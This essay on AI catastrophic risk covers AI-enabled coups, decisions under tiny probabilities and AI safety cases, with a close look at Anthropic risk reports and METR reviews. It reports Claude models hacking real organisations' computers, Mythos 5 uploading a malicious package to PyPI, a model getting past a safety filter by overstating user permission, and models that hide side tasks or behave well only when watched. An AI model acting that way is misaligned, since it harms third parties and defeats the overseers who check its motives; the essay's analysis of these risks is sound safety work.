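Davidson and his co-authors also worry about secret loyalties. An AI might appear to serve a whole government or company while taking orders from one person, and this could be hard to detect. A few officials might also get access to much more capable AI than anyone else has, and use it to increase their power until they could stage a coup.

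Pinker's point that engineers needn't give AI a desire to dominate doesn't address the risk of a coup, because a perfectly obedient AI is what a plotter wants. A coup takes much less ability than defeating humanity, since the plotters have to win only one country. It would usually fall far short of defeat in Karnofsky's sense. But a person who controlled AI that could defeat everyone could order it to do so, or use it to keep everyone else under control permanently.

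This changes Tom's calculation. If he thinks there is a 2% chance that someone controlling such an AI would order it to overpower humanity, the total chance of an attempt rises from 0.1% to about 2.1%. If a halt would also stop such an attempt 10% of the time, it would have a 0.19% chance of averting the loss, and even the $8 trillion halt would be worthwhile. Tom might fairly object that a tyrant would want subjects, so the loss would be smaller than everyone's death, but most people would still pay a great deal to avoid living under such a ruler for good.

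Preventing people from using AI to stage a coup calls for different precautions from preventing an AI from acting on its own. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best models with several other parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Someone who mainly fears that an AI will escape might prefer to keep the best models in one well-guarded project, but that would give the head of the project an enormous advantage over everyone else.

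The two dangers can also make each other worse. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust the AI with the job and couldn't easily use people to control it. An AI that then handed power back to the plotters would still leave everyone else under their rule, although the commenter says the handover would be some evidence that the AI's makers had succeeded in making it obedient.

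### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Karnofsky says he wants to focus on risks that could matter for billions of years. If we count everyone who might live in that time, the loss could easily be a million times larger than $8 quadrillion. The chance needed to justify an $8 trillion halt would then fall from 0.1% to one in a billion. At that level, almost any frightening scenario that nobody can rule out would justify a halt.

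In 2009 Bostrom illustrated the problem with a story about a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. The mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway, and promises to use magic to reward him the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger keeps raising the promised reward until even a tiny chance that he is honest seems to make it worth paying. Most people think Pascal should keep his wallet, but it is hard to say exactly where the reasoning goes wrong.

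One old answer is to ignore very small chances. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested a limit of one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, because such men didn't worry about that risk. Under this rule, Tom could refuse to pay even for the $80 billion programme, which he thinks has a 0.009% chance of saving us. But ten similar programmes, each preventing a different kind of attack, could together have a chance of almost 0.09%, which is above the limit. He would then reject each programme separately but accept them as a package, which makes little sense.

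For AI, though, the estimated risk is large enough to justify some precautions without appealing to minuscule chances or billions of years. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events. If a precaution stopped a tenth of that risk, both estimates would justify spending $80 billion on it, even counting only people alive today. The two groups would disagree about the $8 trillion halt, which needs a 0.1% chance of averting extinction to be worth its cost. Its chance would be 0.3% by the experts' estimate and 0.038% by the superforecasters'.

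### Are the estimates good enough to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the probability of an AI existential catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on their blog AI as Normal Technology, they describe the use of such estimates as "pseudo-quantification". An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier journeys, but there are no earlier cases of superintelligence from which to estimate its risk. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that it may be too late to act by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, but they argue that governments have to set priorities and don't spend much time on the risk of alien invasion either.

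They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also say that policies to restrict AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay on the blog, then called AI Snake Oil, says that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. He leaves open whether governments should restrict AI.

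Englander seems right about this. Narayanan and Kapoor are also right about the $8 trillion halt, if the only case for it is an estimate that could easily be wrong by a factor of eight. But the estimates don't have to be accurate when every plausible one shows that a precaution is worth its cost, as they do for a cheap precaution that has a good chance of working. The same calculation applies to the policies Narayanan and Kapoor prefer. If hospitals and banks improved their computer security, they would also stop many human criminals. That might repay the whole cost, in which case the improvements would be worth making however small the chance that AIs attack.

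Nobody can avoid making some judgement about the risk. A government that rejects an expensive precaution because estimates of the risk are unreliable is acting as though the risk is too low to justify the expense.

### Living at another's mercy

One argument for precaution needs no estimate of whether AIs would attack. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, introduces it with an analogy to flying. Most of us will board a plane that might crash, because it will probably arrive safely and we know roughly what the odds are. But if the best we could hope for was a hijacking in which everybody got off safely after a few traumatic days, we would refuse to board whatever the odds. If even a friendly superintelligence would be bad for us, we could refuse to build one for the same reason.

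The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom gives a reason to think it would be bad for AI to be able to defeat humanity, even if it never did. Pettit revived an idea from ancient Rome, where a slave with a kind master was still a slave. On this view, you are free only if you are not subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other" (*Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, 2024). Someone dominates you in a choice if they have the power to interfere in it more or less at will, whether or not they ever do. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) gives the example of a worker who can speak out about politics only because her employer, who could fire her for it, lets her say what she likes.

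Robert Sparrow, whose argument Luck sets out and criticises, applies this to superintelligence. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky once said that if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Sparrow answers that even a friendly superintelligence could do what it liked with us, so we wouldn't be free. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reaches a similar conclusion about a superintelligence given a limited role in government. People normally deal with a domineering institution by changing its rules or replacing its officials. But here the domination comes from the gap in capability, so a legal right to switch the AI off would do little good if people couldn't use it in practice. Rost thinks Pettit's theory would need new work to cover this case, because it assumes that rulers and citizens have roughly similar minds.

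This is the closest anyone comes to showing that ability alone is a reason for concern, but it still depends partly on motives. Pettit says that someone who doesn't know they have the power to interfere doesn't dominate anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also allows that an inner restraint can reduce domination if it disables a person as a deep-seated neurosis does. If training left an AI as incapable of plotting against us as Lehrer's man is of taking a red sugar ball, the AI might not dominate us, even though it would defeat us if it tried.

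Luck objects that the same reasoning would give us reason to hope that God doesn't exist. An all-powerful God could interfere in our lives whenever he chose, and no one could overthrow him. People who would be glad to learn a good God exists must think that some kinds of domination are acceptable. Luck also imagines a future in which humanity becomes decadent and sets out to destroy every other civilisation in the galaxy. He thinks an AI that could stop us would be better than one that had to obey, so we should want as much freedom as possible without ruling out interference for the right reasons.

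Luck's example is persuasive only because he tells us the AI interferes for the right reasons. We would have to know a lot about an AI's motives before trusting it with the power to interfere, and Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent.

A simpler objection is that being dominated is much better than being dead. People under a kind and all-powerful AI could still fall in love, raise children and write novels. But if Pettit is right, they would lose their freedom as soon as the AI had the power, while they would die only if it attacked. Suppose losing this freedom is 1% as bad as everyone dying. For Tom, the expected loss from being at an AI's mercy is ten times as large as that from an attack (0.9 × 0.01 against 0.9 × 0.001). For Maria, it is a twentieth as large.

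The 1% is a guess, and some people would put it at zero. Luck quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as saying that we want to be the family pet and be taken care of all the time. Most countries already live at the mercy of nine nuclear states, and their citizens rarely think about it. But some governments have made large sacrifices to escape that position, partly because they feared an actual attack. In 1965 Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, then Pakistan's foreign minister, said that if India built an atomic bomb, Pakistanis would get one of their own, even if they had to eat grass.

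## How do risk assessments combine ability and motive?

AI companies have to decide whether to release a model long before anyone knows what AIs would want. They usually assess ability first, because a model that can't cause a harm won't cause it, whatever its motives. Evidence that a model could cause the harm is much less conclusive, because the model may never try.

A model that would almost never try to cause harm is also fairly safe, however capable it is. Tom reasons this way about AIs that could defeat us. But companies prefer to argue from a lack of ability because it is usually easier to find out what a model can't do than what it would never do.

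### Arguing that a system couldn't do it

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Toby Shevlane and colleagues proposed testing models both for dangerous abilities and for the propensity to use them. They suggested treating a system as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming somebody misused it or its own goals were bad. Karnofsky makes the same assumption to argue that humanity would be in trouble. Testers make it as a precaution, since a model that couldn't cause extreme harm even with the worst motives wouldn't cause it with better ones.

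Developers can include such results in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developing a system as well as deploying it, so a company might need a good argument before it starts training.

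In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments a developer can make for an AI's safety into four kinds: that the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy despite being able to cause harm, and, much later, that credible AI advisers consider it safe. The first two work even if the AI is hostile, while the third is a claim about its motives.

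An inability argument is strongest when the model fails tasks much easier than the dangerous one. For example, a model that fails simple chemistry exercises almost certainly can't invent a chemical weapon. The argument has to allow for any help the model could get, including from software, other AIs and people. It also assumes that the model did its best in the tests. Even a strong inability argument doesn't apply to a later model that passes the tests. The developer then needs another argument, however well the new model behaves.

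### When ability is no longer in doubt

A developer whose model could cause serious harm has to show that the model wouldn't do so, or that something would stop it. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which independent experts wrote for governments, treats capability, propensity and deployment conditions separately.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, which anyone can use, has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and computer security. Anthropic relaxes some of them in Mythos and gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. So a company can consider a model too risky to release in one form and safe enough in another, without learning anything new about its abilities or motives.

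A model can also be dangerous before its release. Anthropic judges in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that misaligned behaviour is more likely to lead to catastrophe through use of its models inside the company than through customers' use. The report covers an internal system called Model 2, which Anthropic has no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers some internal use, because of the risk that models will get around the people and systems overseeing them.

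### Why good behaviour is hard to prove

Breaking into a well-protected network once shows that a model has the ability, since that doesn't happen by luck. One harmful act can similarly show that a model is willing to do harm. But a developer who wants to rely on propensity has to show that the model isn't willing to do harm, and good behaviour in any number of tests can't rule out harmful behaviour that is rare or appears only in untested conditions.

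Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p on each occasion, independently of the others. The chance that it behaves well in all n tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper limit used earlier for nuclear weapons, with tests in place of years.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a billion uses |
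| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

These limits are fine for rude answers or broken spreadsheets. They are much less comforting for something that must not happen even once.

They also apply only to conditions like those in the tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking tests in which Claude models got into real organisations' computers. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left Claude connected to the internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. That is about one incident per 120 million transcripts, a rate that seems very low.

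But Claude had no similar opportunity in many of those transcripts, which covered all sorts of work. An earlier search was limited to about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have had internet access during a hacking test. It found three of the four incidents, or one per 47,000 transcripts. That is more than 2,500 times the rate in the broader set, and neither rate measures what Claude would do if it had a real chance of seizing power.

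Small tests are more informative about an AI's ability than about its motives. Failure at an easy task predicts failure at a harder one, but an AI that resists small temptations may give in to a large one. A cashier who has never taken a coin from the till might still take a million dollars if she were sure of getting away with it. Researchers can't give an AI a real chance to defeat humanity to see what it does, and a capable AI may recognise a fake one.

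Besides counting tests, AI companies can learn about a model's motives by examining how they trained it, how similar models turned out and what is going on inside it. This evidence can justify more confidence than the 3/n rule allows, but how much more depends on judgement.

### A worked case: Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, released with the model on 22 September 2026, uses several kinds of argument. Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

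| Question about Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's answer | What the answer rests on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Could it help make a known chemical or biological weapon? | It assumes so | Safeguards, since it grants the ability |
| Could it replace the experts needed for a new one? | No | Lack of ability |
| Could it replace Anthropic's own researchers? | No, it is far from doing so | Lack of ability |
| Could it develop new kinds of cyberattack? | It sees no indication of this | Lack of ability, with safeguards as well |
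| Would misaligned behaviour lead to catastrophe? | The risk is low | Propensity, limited ability to act unnoticed, and safeguards |

Anthropic's conclusion about new weapons, that Opus 5.5 remains below CB-2, is reasonable, but outsiders can measure little margin between the model and that threshold. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. But Anthropic called its judgement about Mythos 5.1 somewhat uncertain, so its judgement about Opus 5.5 must be uncertain too.

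Later results suggest that the margin is shrinking. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz describes tests in which teams used the newer Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific problems for up to 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. However, no team using any model scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but he complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what score would count as reaching it. Without a score set in advance, it is much harder to trust the argument that the model lacks the ability.

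A model's ability to speed up AI research matters because it could soon lead to more dangerous models. Anthropic says its internal measures don't show AI doubling the company's pace of development for a sustained period. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a preliminary check of how the model might affect AI research. The testing organisation METR had access to the model for ten working days and gave it five tasks. Anthropic considers METR's findings consistent with its own conclusion.

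METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, METR also estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, with a newer internal model. If the case for safety depends on staying below 2, an estimate of 1.9 leaves almost no margin. However, the ability to speed up research this much is far from the ability to defeat humanity, so a company's case for safety could fail without anyone being in immediate danger.

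The answer about misalignment is the hardest to support. Instead of repeating the whole argument for Opus 5.5, Anthropic refers to its August report, which was mainly about Mythos 5 and Model 2. The argument therefore depends on the new model being no worse than those two. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) offers some evidence for this, since the model had the best scores so far on an automated test of behaviour in thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. These additions should catch repeats of known failures, but Anthropic accepts that its testing still has limits.

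### The case for a low misalignment risk

Anthropic's August report divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the skills needed to do serious harm unnoticed. Three more concern the models' motives. Anthropic expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, or from hidden misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances, and it thinks hidden, severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely.

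Two claims are about safeguards such as monitoring and isolated test environments. Anthropic thinks these safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or occasional misalignment, but it calls this only "somewhat likely" if a model were misaligned everywhere. The last two claims are that Anthropic has considered enough ways for things to go wrong, and that there is little risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned.

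Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that its new models don't have severe misalignment hidden throughout their behaviour: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training designed to be adversarial, the way it trained the new models, and its tests of them. Anthropic thinks each reason alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could well make it very unlikely, unless they share a weakness. For example, if models have learned to behave well whenever someone might be watching, the good record of earlier models and the good test results of the new ones could both be misleading.

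The claim about covert capabilities therefore supports much of the rest of the argument. A model that can't hide bad motives will probably reveal them in testing, and one that can't act unnoticed will probably trigger a safeguard. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic made a separate claim that the model couldn't undermine the tests of its motives, and supported it partly by citing the model's limited reliability on complex tasks. So a developer that turns to evidence about propensity may still be relying on an argument that the model lacks certain abilities.

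A made-up example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose there is a 10% chance that training has produced a badly misaligned model, and a well-behaved model always passes tests of its motives. A misaligned model that is bad at hiding passes 10% of the time, and safeguards then fail to stop it 20% of the time. For one that is good at hiding, those figures are 90% and 80%.

| | Chance that a model which passes is misaligned | Chance that it is misaligned and safeguards fail |
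| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad at hiding | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Good at hiding | 9.1% | 7.3% |

The risk is about 33 times as high for the model that hides well, even though training was no more likely to give it bad motives. Multiplying a low estimate of the chance of bad motives by a low estimate of the chance that safeguards fail would miss this difference, because a model's skill at hiding can make both estimates wrong.

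The first limitation Anthropic lists in its August report is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at completing side tasks without being detected and at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company and found misbehaviour in fewer than one in 10,000 of the outputs it covered. In some cases the model worked around a safety filter, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own, and that monitoring found no overtly malicious acts or long-running deception. This is fairly good evidence that the model rarely misbehaves carelessly, but weaker evidence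 about deliberate plots, because a model that was plotting would try to avoid detection.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic had rated the risk from misalignment lower before the summer of 2026. METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

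Anthropic called the risk from its next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, very low but higher than before. It had found errors in its own training, monitoring, testing and security, and admitted that the same rigour wouldn't be enough for more capable models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, still describes the alignment risk from another recent model, Fable 5, as very low.

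Six days later, Anthropic disclosed the first three hacking incidents. The August report raised the risk to "low", which Anthropic attributes to its greater uncertainty after the incidents. In August, after disclosing the first three, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. METR's remark about weeks without a major incident was still correct, since the January incident happened in a test rather than in public use. But it was already in Anthropic's records, unnoticed, while METR was reviewing the model.

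In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most people install Python software. It wrote repeatedly in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic then edited the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, and ran the model from that point. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still went ahead with the attack.

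Anthropic probably learned more about the model's propensities from this experiment than it would have from thousands of routine tests, because the experiment tested the most innocent explanation, that the model attacked only because it thought nothing was real. The result shows a serious disregard for other people's property, but it doesn't show that the model was seeking power, since it may have attacked in pursuit of a narrower goal.

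Verbal risk ratings are a poor guide to expensive choices because it is hard to say how much riskier "low" is than "very low". Suppose a reader takes "very low" to mean a 0.1% chance that everyone dies and "low" to mean a 1% chance. If the $8 trillion halt discussed earlier would prevent a tenth of the risk, it isn't worth its cost at 0.1% but just about breaks even at 1%. A reader who attaches other numbers to the same words could reach the opposite decision.

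### Outside checks

Outsiders have had an easier time checking ability than motives. METR's test of Opus 5.5 focused on AI research and explicitly didn't assess whether the model had particular alignment properties. METR saw a private version of the August report and extensive unpublished data for its November review of the report's research section.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had much less information for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they wrote for METR. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

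This seems backwards, because claims about motives are harder to establish and leave more to the company's judgement. An evaluator can measure a model's programming skill by giving it programs to write. To judge whether the model is trustworthy, an evaluator may need to see how the company trained it, what monitoring has caught and which incidents the company has investigated. Jurkovic and colleagues expect later reviews to have different terms, because Anthropic has since announced that it will give independent evaluators more access.

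The August report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude may well notice mistakes that people have missed, and people can check any it points out. But its approval would be much weaker evidence than its criticism, because a misaligned model would also have reason to approve.
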